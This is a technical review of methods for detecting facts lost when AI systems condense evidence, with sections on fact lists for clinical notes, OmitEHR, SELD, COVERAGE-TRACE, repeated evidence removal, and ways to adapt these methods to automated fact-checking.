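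3. A model checks whether the summary states each fact fully, partly or not at all, and looks again at any that seem absent.
4. The program flags the summary if any critical fact is absent.

In the example of the invented stroke drug, the summary kept only the trial in which strokes fell by half. The list for the claim "The drug halves the risk of stroke" might look like this.

| Fact in the evidence set | Grade | Does the summary state it? |
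|---|---|---|
| In one trial, 2% of treated and 4% of untreated patients had strokes | Critical | Yes |
| That trial covered only patients over 65 with high blood pressure | Critical | No |
| A second trial found no difference | Critical | No |
| Serious bleeding rose from 1% to 3% among treated patients | Supporting | No |

The program would flag this summary and name the age limit and the second trial as missing. If the summary had left out only the bleeding, the program would not have flagged it. Changing the rule so that a missing supporting fact also triggers a flag raised detection in the clinical notes to 59.0%, but it also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, since a good note leaves out many minor facts.

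Most of the benefit comes from asking about each fact separately. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list gave 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts loses much of their benefit. With 38 facts on the list, one absence lowers the average by less than three percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the small gaps in clean notes. In a test on 131 notes with omissions and 47 clean ones, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule in step 4 used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

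A model's list of missing facts can be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* shows that models answering without reasoning first are better at judging items than at listing them. Given a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", Qwen2.5 models reached an F1 of 0.60 to 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list all the words that fit. Reasoning almost eliminated the gap for GPT-5.1. But the rule in these experiments was simple and stated in the question, and no such rule identifies the facts a verdict needs.

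Fox and colleagues' lists were nearly complete by one measure. After the researchers discarded three of the 30 lists for failing the audit, the rest included 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for invented consultations. Lists may be less complete for an evidence set, which can run to dozens of documents rather than a single conversation.

### What the two detectors catch

The four-step pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean notes. The GEPA prompt, which lists and checks the facts in a single call, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. The GEPA figures come from running the prompt three times and flagging a note when at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10.

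Suppose a system produces 1,000 summaries, 300 of which have an omission, and the detectors work exactly as well as they did on the clinical notes.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with omissions flagged, out of 300 | 74 | 111 |
| Summaries with omissions missed | 226 | 189 |
| Sound summaries flagged, out of 700 | 19 | 43 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 72% |
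| Share of unflagged summaries with an omission | 25% | 22% |

A flag from either detector is worth following up, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that nothing is missing, since it lowers the chance of an omission only from 30% to 25% or 22%, depending on the detector. The false-alarm figures are also rough. The pipeline flagged three of 112 clean notes, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate corresponds to about 6 to 53 false flags among the 700 sound summaries.

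Both detectors did better on omissions graded critical, catching 39.7% and 58.9% of them. The pipeline cost $0.45 per note, about ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact and rates its importance. With the single prompt, the reviewer gets only a score below 10 and has to search the transcript for what is missing.

The pipeline's coverage score detects invented or altered statements poorly. Its paired score on them was 0.661, lower than any of the eight ordinary judges scored, while the single prompt scored 0.978. A system that uses the pipeline would still need a separate faithfulness check.

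One objection to the pipeline's result is that the researchers built the test much as the pipeline detects omissions, by listing facts from transcripts, partly with the same models. They reply that a simpler fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different model making the list, had a similar paired score. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, who develop evaluation software commercially.

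It is also unclear how much of the single prompt's performance comes from listing facts. A plain prompt asking for a score on support and completeness, with the same allowance for reasoning, had practically the same paired score on omissions (0.670 against 0.669). The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would also have given a usable rule for flagging notes.

### Facts that survive somewhere else

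Both detectors missed nearly all omissions in which a fact was removed from its main place in the note but restated elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis still refers to it. The pipeline caught none of these 57 omissions, and the single prompt caught four (7%), hardly more than its false-alarm rate.

A closed question works poorly in this case because the note still states the fact. Fox and colleagues argue that something is still missing, since the surviving mention was usually under a different heading, where only someone reading the whole note would find it. They suggest checking each section separately but have not tried it.

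Evidence summaries seldom have fixed sections, so a plain restatement would usually do no harm. Without these 57 cases, the pipeline caught 31% of the omissions and the single prompt 44%, which may be fairer figures for fact-checking. It is more worrying when a qualifier is separated from the result it limits. One paragraph of a merged summary might state that a trial enrolled only patients over 65, and another that the drug halves strokes. A presence check would find the age limit and pass the summary, even though the claim about strokes now seems to apply to everyone.

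### Real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran the detectors on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, where the errors were real and so less clear-cut than planted ones. A panel had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found nothing wrong with the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of those without errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

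At those rates, the pipeline would flag about 155 of the 300 summaries with omissions and 157 of the 700 sound ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that were acceptable under the panel's standards. After the researchers reset the threshold on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, close to its original performance. A threshold chosen on artificial errors therefore needs to be reset on real data before use.

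The pipeline's explanations were more encouraging than its error rates. For 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it appeared to identify the same missing fact as the panel. However, the researchers matched the facts by wording, and no one confirmed the matches.

### Learning what matters from people's summaries

Step 2 of the pipeline depends on which facts a model rates as critical, and these ratings can vary widely between models. When two language models graded the same clinical details without written guidance, they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). A different pair of models, given a written grading guide, reached 0.66.

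In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead use clinicians' past decisions to judge what is important. Each summary a doctor writes of a hospital stay shows which parts of the patient's file the doctor chose to include. The researchers used files from 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences in total.

1. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence in a file according to whether the clinician's summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out.
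2. A small model learned to predict from the sentence and its context whether a clinician would include it.
3. For a new patient, the small model ranks all the sentences in the file and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks whether the new AI-written summary covers each of the 100, and the program shows the uncovered ones as possible omissions.

The trained model predicted the labels slightly better than GPT-5-mini did when asked directly which sentences a physician would include. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking an included sentence above an omitted one, was 0.828, against 0.806 for GPT-5-mini. This small difference is weak evidence that the trained model is better, because GPT-5-mini had also made the labels, and they agreed only moderately with clinicians' own.

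A blinded review gives stronger evidence. Two clinicians examined the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from each method for 25 AI-written summaries.

| Method | Confirmed by at least one clinician, per summary | Confirmed by both, per summary |
|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 5.64 | 2.84 |
| Language model judges importance | 3.32 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR also cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth as much as the other method, because a language model reads 100 sentences instead of the whole file.

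The review measured how many suggestions were right, but not how many omissions the method missed. It could have missed many, because the top 100 sentences contained on average only 52% of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' summaries, and step 4 never checks the rest. The reviewers also saw a short machine-written explanation beside each suggestion, which may have swayed them, and the review included no deliberately bad suggestions to test how often they would approve one. All the records came from one medical centre.

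### What could play this part in fact-checking

Lin and colleagues expect their method to work for any kind of summary that clinicians have written in the past. In fact-checking, the nearest equivalent is a published fact-check article and the sources it cites. A developer could label each source sentence by whether the article used it, and train a model to predict this label from the sentence and the claim. AVeriTeC and the PolitiFact collection that Tang and colleagues used to test TRACER contain thousands of suitable claims.

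The claim has to be part of the model's input, because a sentence about bleeding may be essential to one claim about a drug and irrelevant to another. This problem did not arise in OmitEHR, because all its summaries had the same purpose.

Fact-check articles are also biased, because journalists write them after reaching a verdict and select evidence to explain it. Hospital summaries probably share this bias to a lesser degree. A model trained on the journalists' choices might learn to value whatever supports the verdict and to ignore a dissenting study, though an omission detector should notice when such a study is missing. The articles don't list the sources that the journalists read but didn't use. Training on articles about disputed claims, where the journalist had to present both sides, might reduce the problem.

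General categories of omission could also guide the model. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* describes prompts that have a language model group the omissions in misleading texts into five to eight types, such as missing comparison figures or background. The clinical results suggest that adding such categories to a judge's prompt would not be enough, since a judge that scored several general qualities of a note separately had a paired score of only 0.568 on omissions. The categories may be more useful for deciding which concrete facts to put on the list.

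### What carries over from clinical notes

The main finding probably carries over to evidence summaries. Models found extra text more easily than missing text in poems, code, answer keys and clinical notes, and there is no obvious reason why summaries should be different. The method of turning one open question into a list of closed ones also isn't specific to medicine.

The detection rates for clinical notes don't apply to fact-checking. They changed severely even between planted errors and real notes, and moving from a consultation to evidence for a claim is a larger change. A clinical note should record most of what matters in one conversation, whereas a claim-focused summary should discard nearly everything in a large and often contradictory set of documents. The fact list must therefore include both sides of a contradiction and the source of each. The grades would also need a new definition,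 and a natural one is that a fact is critical if omitting it could change the verdict.

The amount of evidence is also a practical problem. Listing facts from the passages that reach the summariser would take little compute, but it could reveal only what the summariser lost. To find what the selection step lost, a model would have to list facts from everything the search returned, which was about 70,000 words per claim in the system by Chen, Kim and colleagues.

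Neither Fox and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested their detectors on fact-checking evidence or measured whether acting on a flag improves verdicts. The benchmark by Man and colleagues would be a reasonable place to start, since it lists the propositions that each source text should contribute. A developer could run a detector on summaries of those texts and count how often it correctly identifies a missing proposition.

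## Changing the evidence to test whether a summary or an answer depends on it

A developer can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes, instead of asking a language model what a summary lacks. The usual test asks the reader model the same question twice, first with the full evidence and then with the condensed version. If the answers match, the developer treats the condensation as harmless.

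Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, give an invented example of how this can go wrong. A travel guide to the United States contains the sentence "Drive on the right", and condensation removes it. A model that reads the shortened guide still answers "the right" when asked which side cars drive on, because that is its default, so the check passes. A second model given the same shortened guide has a different default and answers "the left".

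Lei and Liu use the term "silent evidence loss" for cases where a condensed text has lost some of the evidence for an answer, but the reader model gives the same answer as before. The term applies even if the answer is wrong or the lost evidence isn't indispensable.

### Why an answer can survive

An answer may stay the same after evidence is removed because the model learned the fact in training, gives a default answer, or still has enough support in the remaining text. Only the last reason is harmless, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which one applies.

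In fact-checking, a model's default verdict can come from the wording of the claim. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, trained Longformer, a small language model, to label climate claims from social media without any evidence. It labeled 61.8% of the claims correctly, the highest accuracy of all the models they tested, including the two best systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which used evidence. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the wording of the claims gave clues to the labels. A model that judges by such clues gives the same verdict no matter how much of the evidence is lost in condensation.

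General language models also reach verdicts without the right evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen 3.5 on 300 AVeriTeC claims, pairing each claim with evidence that annotators had written for other claims on related topics. The version with nine billion parameters reached a verdict other than "not enough information" on 43 claims, compared with 203 when it had the right evidence. The version with 27 billion did so on 21, compared with 146. Most of the verdicts reached without the right evidence were correct (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21), so a check that compared only verdicts would have passed many of them.

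Memory may explain some such verdicts, but a chance match in wording can also produce them. In one variant of the system, copies of the smaller model propose quotations as evidence and another copy audits them. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, this variant returned "refuted" and quoted a passage about "a prank website called React 365". The passage came from an unrelated story and shared only the number 365 with the claim.

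Lei and Liu measured how often four open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, gave the same answer to a question after losing evidence. They deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as supporting the answer and, separately, an unmarked sentence of equal length. In 63% to 78% of these pairs in their development data, neither deletion changed the answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, the models repeated 18% to 22% of their correct answers when given a version of the text that the dataset labels as insufficient to answer the question.

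In 751 pairs, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer, or of something linking the question to it, yet the model's answer didn't change. Memory from training explains few of these cases, since the model could answer correctly without any text in only 87 of them. Larger models would probably remember more.

The loss can also affect other models that read the same text. When one model's answer did not change after a supporting sentence was deleted, the deletion still changed a second model's answer more often than the control deletion did in 6 of 10 pairings. The deletion clearly lowered the second model's score in only one of the 10, so the evidence that silent loss is common is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

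### Comparing the answers a model doesn't give

Lei and Liu's detector, SELD, compares the log-probabilities that a language model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it starts to write an answer, whereas the answer shows only the token that was chosen. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the chance that the answer starts with that token.

1. The reader model processes the question with the full evidence, and the program records the log-probability of every token that could start the answer.
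2. The program does the same with the condensed evidence.
3. It centres each list by subtracting the list's average from every entry.
4. It treats the two centred lists as vectors, finds the cosine of the angle between them, and subtracts it from one.

$$\text{SELD} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the centred list for the full evidence and $b$ is the one for the condensed evidence. A score of 0 means the model's preferences have the same pattern for both, and a higher score means the pattern has changed.

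As an invented example, suppose the question is where a trial took place and the model's vocabulary has only four words. The scores below are log-probabilities with a constant added to make the numbers simpler. Centring removes the constant.

| Evidence | France | Spain | Italy | Peru | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, 0, −1, −1) |
| Summary A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, −1, 0, −1) |
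| Summary B | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1, 0, −0.5, −0.5) |

The model answers "France" every time. For summary A, the dot product of the centred lists is 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5, and each list has a length of √6, so the score is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. The score is above 0 because Spain and Italy have swapped places among the rejected answers. For summary B, every centred entry is half its original value. The score is 0 because the two lists point in the same direction: the model is less confident, but the relative gaps between its answers are unchanged.

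Other measures rank these summaries in the opposite order. The probability of "France" is 81% with the full evidence, 81% with summary A and 55% with summary B, so a check on the probability of the original answer would flag only B. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is also higher for B (about 0.041) than for A (about 0.017).

Lei and Liu explain the difference by splitting the squared distance between the centred lists into two parts:

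$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \left(\lVert a \rVert - \lVert b \rVert\right)^2 + 2\,\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert \cdot \text{SELD}$$

The first part measures the change in confidence, and the second part measures the change in pattern. In the example, the squared distance is 2 for summary A, all from the change in pattern, and 1.5 for summary B, all from the change in confidence. Jensen–Shannon divergence mixes the two changes and, at ordinary settings, gives most of the weight to the few most likely tokens.

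Those tokens matter little for detecting silent loss. SELD did just as well when the researchers ignored the 1,000 most likely tokens and much worse when they used only the top ten, so the signs of missing evidence were in tokens the model was very unlikely to produce.

### Deletions of equal length

Deleting more text usually changes a model's output more, so a detector could appear accurate just by measuring how much text was deleted. Lei and Liu prevented this by pairing each deletion of a supporting sentence with the deletion of another sentence from the same paragraph with exactly the same number of tokens. A detector ranks a pair correctly if it gives the supporting deletion the higher score, and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

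The main test used 2,414 new questions, the same four models and 4,459 pairs. The researchers finalized the inputs, code and two main comparisons before running any model. The next table covers the pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer.

| Measure | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% |
| Relevance of the deleted sentence to the question | 75.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 70.3% |
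| Drop in the likelihood of the original answer | 53.9% |
| Whether the answer changed | 50.0% |

In one pair, the question was whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. The supporting deletion removed the sentence giving Lang's birthplace, and the control deletion removed a sentence about an expedition he led. The model answered "No" both times. SELD was higher for the supporting deletion (0.0034) than for the control (0.0009), while Jensen–Shannon divergence was higher for the control. The researchers chose this case because it shows the method working. SELD correctly ranked 535 pairs that Jensen–Shannon divergence did not, but in 528 others SELD scored the supporting deletion no higher than the control.

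The second row of the table comes from a reranker, a small model that scores how relevant a text is to a question. The reranker needs nothing from the reader model. SELD beat it by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 10), so much of what SELD detects in this test can also be detected from the deleted words. In fact-checking, though, relevance to the claim is a poor guide to some of the most important omissions, such as the bleeding in the stroke example.

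SELD also outperformed Jensen–Shannon divergence on the output of a real compressor. Lei and Liu took texts that LLMLingua-2 had cut to half their length and made two versions of each, one without the supporting words and one without the same number of other words. They then refilled both versions to the same length. SELD ranked 83.2% of these pairs correctly, compared with 74.4% for Jensen–Shannon divergence. Among questions whose answer never changed, the figures were 77.6% and 63.9%.

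### Limits on naturally compressed text

A fact-checking system has to detect whether a single summary has lost something, without a matched pair to compare. SELD's results are much weaker under conditions closer to this, according to the supplement to Lei and Liu's paper.

The researchers compressed the texts for 4,831 questions with LLMLingua-2 at three settings and with Provence, which selects whole sentences. They then looked for outputs that kept either at least 90% or at most 10% of the supporting text without changing the answer. Only 6 of the 48 combinations of model, data set and compressor had enough of both kinds, all with Provence. In those six, SELD's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

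Most of LLMLingua-2's outputs fell between the two extremes. The researchers compared pairs of outputs that had kept similar amounts of text overall and checked whether the one with less supporting text had the higher score. SELD and Jensen–Shannon divergence both did about as well as guessing. One reason is that a score of 0.003 may be large for one question and small for another, so no single threshold works for all questions.

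Asking a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, whether the passages alone contained enough information to answer the question often worked at least as well as SELD. Of 23 comparisons on Provence's outputs, 8 clearly favored the larger model, 4 clearly favored SELD, and 11 were undecided.

SELD is also less accurate at detecting lost answers than checking whether the answer has changed. On another collection of compressed texts, the answer check had an AUROC of about 0.97, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for SELD. Combining the two worked better than either alone when the test included both lost answers and silent losses, but the silent losses again came from single-sentence deletions.

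In fact-checking, the answer would be a verdict, and nobody has tested whether SELD works when the first token must be one of four labels. The score also requires the reader model to process the full evidence, which condensation is meant to avoid. The check makes most sense when a small model can run it once and many people or larger models will then reuse the summary.

### Replacing one fact in the source

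SELD gives a single score for the whole text and doesn't identify what is missing. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests one fact at a time. It changes the fact in the source, leaves the summary alone, and measures whether a language model is then less likely to write that summary.

The measurement starts with the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. For a source $X$ and a summary $S$ with tokens $s_1$ to $s_T$,

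$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

The program calculates this once with the original source and once with an edited source $X'$, in which a plausible alternative replaces the fact. The difference is

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

A large $\Delta$ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a $\Delta$ near zero suggests an omission. The omission score is $-\Delta$, averaged over up to three different replacements.

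In the example of the invented stroke drug, the program might change "patients over 65" to "patients over 40" in the trial report. Suppose one summary mentions the age limit, and its average log-probability falls from −1.20 to −1.35, so $\Delta$ is 0.15. A second summary omits the age limit, and its average log-probability falls only from −1.10 to −1.11, so $\Delta$ is 0.01. The second summary has the higher omission score (−0.01 against −0.15), so the program would rank it as more likely to lack the age limit.

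Averaging over tokens makes $\Delta$ depend on the summary's length. If the edit lowers the log-probability of one token by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, $\Delta$ is 0.15 in a summary of 20 tokens but only 0.015 in one of 200. A long summary could therefore contain a fact and still get a score low enough to suggest an omission.

The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. Each pair was a reference summary and a copy missing one fact, such as a quantity, a qualification or the reason for a decision. In one copy, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". The researchers then replaced "three quarters" in the transcript with "two thirds", "one half" and "one third".

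| Test | AUROC across four scoring models |
|---|---|
| Several replacements for the fact | 0.764–0.825 |
| One replacement | 0.713–0.779 |
| Deleting the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Using replacements meant for other cases | 0.533–0.553 |
| One replacement, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The researchers also ran eight other detectors, the best of which, an NLI model, reached 0.640. Several of the others were local imitations of published methods, so this is not a full comparison with the field. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it once, and deletion doesn't require a plausible alternative. In control tests, changes outside the relevant passage had almost no effect, so the signal comes from that passage.

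The last row shows a more serious problem. A summary often copies the source's words, and changing those words in the source can make the summary less likely even when the meaning stays the same. For example, if both say "half", replacing it with "50%" in the source might lower the summary's likelihood. When the researchers measured the effect of such paraphrases on 76 of the pairs and subtracted it, most of the method's advantage over guessing disappeared. An abstractive summary that rewords a fact could be especially hard to assess.

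The test set has weaknesses too. An automatic audit found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, though excluding them changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. Some of the "omissions" are also distortions. In one altered summary, "titanium" became "lighter alloy", which a faithfulness check might catch. Qualifications are the category closest to lost qualifiers in fact-checking. With one replacement on one model, their AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.888 for quantities, but these groups had only 24 and 20 pairs, respectively.

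To use COVERAGE-TRACE, a developer would first need a list of facts to test. With 39 facts, about as many as Fox and colleagues' program extracted from a medical consultation, and three replacements for each, the model would have to score the summary 118 times. Asking a language model whether the summary states each fact is simpler and, unlike this method, doesn't require treating a change of wording as a change of content.

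### Removing the evidence round after round

Deng and colleagues test the verdict model instead of the summary by repeatedly removing the sentences the model has just cited, for up to four rounds. If a model keeps its verdict after all of its evidence has been removed, comparing its verdicts before and after condensation can't reveal a loss.

They calculate three scores from the model's accuracy before any removal ($a_0$) and after each round ($a_1$ to $a_4$), always counting the original label as correct:

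$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

$$\text{end-state retention} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}$$

$$\text{ideal offset} = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

A model that relied only on the evidence would score 100% on all three measures. The second measure's name is misleading, since a high score means the model retained little. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, GPT-4o-mini, for example, labelled 83.4% of the claims correctly with the full evidence and about 31% after one removal, so its immediate sensitivity was 63%.

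The results on FEVER are unusually bad for models without special training. The next table shows how much of its accuracy Llama 3.1 8B kept after four removals on each data set, with and without training for fact-checking.

| Data set | No special training | Ordinary training | Training with evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 32% | 89% | 0% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 7% | 85% | 0% |
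| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 27% | 92% | 0% |
| Check-COVID (COVID-19 claims) | 7% | 82% | 0% |

On the three data sets other than FEVER, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-32B each kept less than 4% of their accuracy after four removals. Deng and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models rely more on memory than on the evidence is too strong for these data sets, although four rounds of deletion may leave so little text in a short scientific abstract that abstaining becomes easy. The first removal is closer to what condensation does, and after it the untrained models kept between 20% and 63% of their accuracy. When their verdicts changed, they nearly always abstained, and no model switched between "supported" and "refuted" in more than 3% of cases on average.

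The researchers also looked inside the model for signs that it was relying on memory. As they removed evidence, Llama's internal state moved towards its state when it judged the claim without any documents. The shift was small on SciFact, where the measure of alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456. Some shift is likely anyway, because a prompt with fewer evidence sentences is more like a prompt with none.

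Their proposed training method, REAL, produced the model in the last column of the table. For each claim, training minimises the sum of two losses, one for the full text and one for the text without the evidence sentences:

$$L = -\log P(\text{verdict, evidence} \mid \text{claim, full text}) - \log P(\text{not enough information} \mid \text{claim, text without the evidence})$$

The second half can train a model incorrectly if the shortened text still contains evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify a verdict but did not mark every sentence that would justify it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three language models look for further evidence and added the sentences that at least two of them chose.

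The extra evidence mainly helped the model cite the right sentences. On the climate claims, the share with both a correct verdict and at least one correct citation was 62% after ordinary training. It rose to 75% with the extra evidence alone, then fell to 69% when the researchers also trained the model on texts without evidence. Learning to abstain therefore made the model do worse on claims that could be settled, though on SciFact the drop was only about one percentage point.

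REAL addresses a complete loss of evidence better than a partial one. A summary of the stroke trials that keeps the successful trial and drops the other still contains strong evidence for "supported". The training would not teach the model to abstain in that case, because every shortened text it used had lost all of its known evidence.

### Deleting evidence and altering it

Deleting evidence and altering it test different things, so a change in accuracy should be interpreted differently in each case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) did both, using 190 English claims, 181 of them false, and evidence from fact-checking articles. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 80.0% of the claims when the evidence was intact. Accuracy fell to 55.8% when Shah deleted some of the sentences most similar to the claim, and to 22.1% when she instead changed important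 details in such sentences. More severe changes lowered it to 16.8%.

Shah treats the fall in accuracy as a lack of robustness, which is right if the aim is to resist misinformation. But the same fall is a good sign in a test of whether a verdict depends on the evidence, because the model followed the text. After a deletion, the model should ideally abstain if the remaining text no longer settles the claim. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a model that abstained from one that reversed its verdict.

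The prompt also affects how much a model follows altered evidence. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, each on trivia questions it could answer from memory, by supplying a document edited to support a wrong answer. One prompt told the models to trust the documents even if these seemed mistaken, and the other let the models rely on memory.

| Model | Adopted the wrong answer, told to trust documents | Adopted the wrong answer, free to use memory |
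|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 26% |

Even with the stricter prompt, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false answer at least four times out of five. This protects users from planted errors, but it also makes an unchanged answer poor evidence that the model never received the edited passage, since the model may have received it and rejected it. Testing with claims about events after the model's training, or with fictional names like those in the benchmark by Man and colleagues, would reduce this problem.

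### What each test needs and can prove

The tests differ most in how much access they require to the language model.

| Test | What the developer needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Answers from the full and condensed evidence | Condensation changed the answer |
| SELD | Both texts and the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens | One edit of a text probably removed more evidence than another of the same length |
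| COVERAGE-TRACE | The source, a list of facts, and log-probabilities for every token of the summary | The summary's likelihood depends on how the source words a particular fact |
| Repeated removal | Verdicts and cited sentences | The verdict survives without the evidence the model cited |

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can compare answers or remove evidence repeatedly. SELD needs a model the developer hosts, or one whose provider reveals the whole distribution. COVERAGE-TRACE needs the probabilities of a text the developer supplies, which not every provider offers. The scoring model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the summary, so a developer could check a commercial model's summaries with a small open model.

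A negative result proves less than a positive one in every row of the table. If two articles both report that a trial covered only patients over 65, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both changes the verdict. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) found a related effect in questions that need two pieces of evidence, where removing both did far more harm than removing either one. To find such dependencies, a developer has to delete passages in combination. Testing every pair among 20 passages takes 190 further runs for a single claim.

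## Building a system that keeps more context

Deleting passages in every combination takes too much computation for routine use, and checks that need less computation miss many omissions. It therefore helps to design a system that loses less context in the first place and abstains when it can't identify the evidence for a verdict.

### Sentences that make sense alone

A system can keep more context by rewriting each evidence sentence so that it makes sense outside its article. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Articles to Premises* when they built PrimeFacts, a collection of evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles.

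Journalists usually link to a source when they state an important fact, so the program uses those links to find important facts. It first removes sentences that state the verdict. From the remaining sentences, it collects those that link to a source the journalist also named in the article's reference list. There were 49,718 such links, or about four per article. For each linked sentence, a language model reads the whole article and rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense alone. For example, "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019". An identifier connects each new sentence to the original, so a reviewer can compare the two.

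The researchers also let the model pick key points from anywhere in the article, with at most as many key points as there were linked sentences. They then searched the whole collection for each claim with BM25, the word-matching formula, and asked six language models to judge the claims from the evidence in each form. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first result from the right article, averaged over all claims.

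| Evidence | Mean reciprocal rank | Right evidence found in top ten | Macro F1, two labels | Macro F1, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked sentences, unchanged | 0.43 | 21% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Linked sentences, rewritten | 0.59 | 36% | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Points the model chose | 0.84 | 53% | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Rewriting improved the search results for all six models, though for Qwen3-14B the mean reciprocal rank rose only to 0.46. These gains are probably overstated, because the rewriting prompt included the same claim that was later used for the search. The model could make a sentence easier to find by borrowing the claim's words, but someone checking a new claim on the same subject would search with different words.

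The effect on verdicts is more relevant to condensation. With two labels, rewriting raised macro F1 by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. But this test left out PolitiFact's "Half True" claims, which depend heavily on missing context. The five-label test included them, and the gain there ranged from 0 to 7 points.

For every model, switching from the rewritten sentences to freely chosen points raised the two-label score by 6 to 12 points, more than rewriting had, although Sahitaj and colleagues describe this gain as the smaller of the two. Links therefore miss much of what matters in an article. Some of the freely chosen points may also contain the journalist's own reasoning, which a system wouldn't find in ordinary web pages.

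To check that rewriting preserved content, the researchers used an NLI model to test whether each new sentence entailed the original. Llama 3.3's rewritten sentences scored 0.67 on average, while its freely chosen points scored 0.39. This test can detect lost content but can miss added errors. For example, if the model had added the wrong month to the sentence about Zelenskyy, the new sentence would still entail the original. The researchers also examined 100 sentences of each kind from another model, Qwen3-235B, and found no factual inconsistencies.

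A developer could use the same method on any article before summarising it, with one model call per sentence and the full article as input each time. The developer would need to change the prompt, which includes instructions to add names, numbers and dates but not conditions or hedges. For the invented stroke drug, the result should be "In a trial of patients over 65 with high blood pressure, strokes fell by half". Sahitaj and colleagues did not measure how many qualifiers survived. They also acknowledge that their method lists facts separately even when the journalist's conclusion depends on combining them.

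### Exact quotations

Copying avoids the risk of rewriting, but language models don't always copy accurately. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, gave 16 models 186 pairs of a Czech or Slovak claim and a relevant text. The models had to copy out the shortest passages that supported the claim. Mixtral 8x7B produced invalid output for 61.8% of the pairs, and a common error across the models was returning a passage that didn't appear word for word in the text. Larger models generally did better, with exceptions such as gpt-oss-120b. Today's leading models may copy more reliably, but a developer can easily check this instead of assuming it.

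The check is a string match, so it needs no model calls. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues describe in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a program standardises spaces, dashes and quotation marks, then searches the passage that the model cited for the quotation as one unbroken string. It drops any quotation it can't find, and any with fewer than two words or eight characters.

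A system can prevent copying errors by having the model return sentence numbers and letting ordinary code fetch the text. Jarolím and colleagues suggest using constrained decoding to limit the model, at each step, to words that continue a passage in the source.

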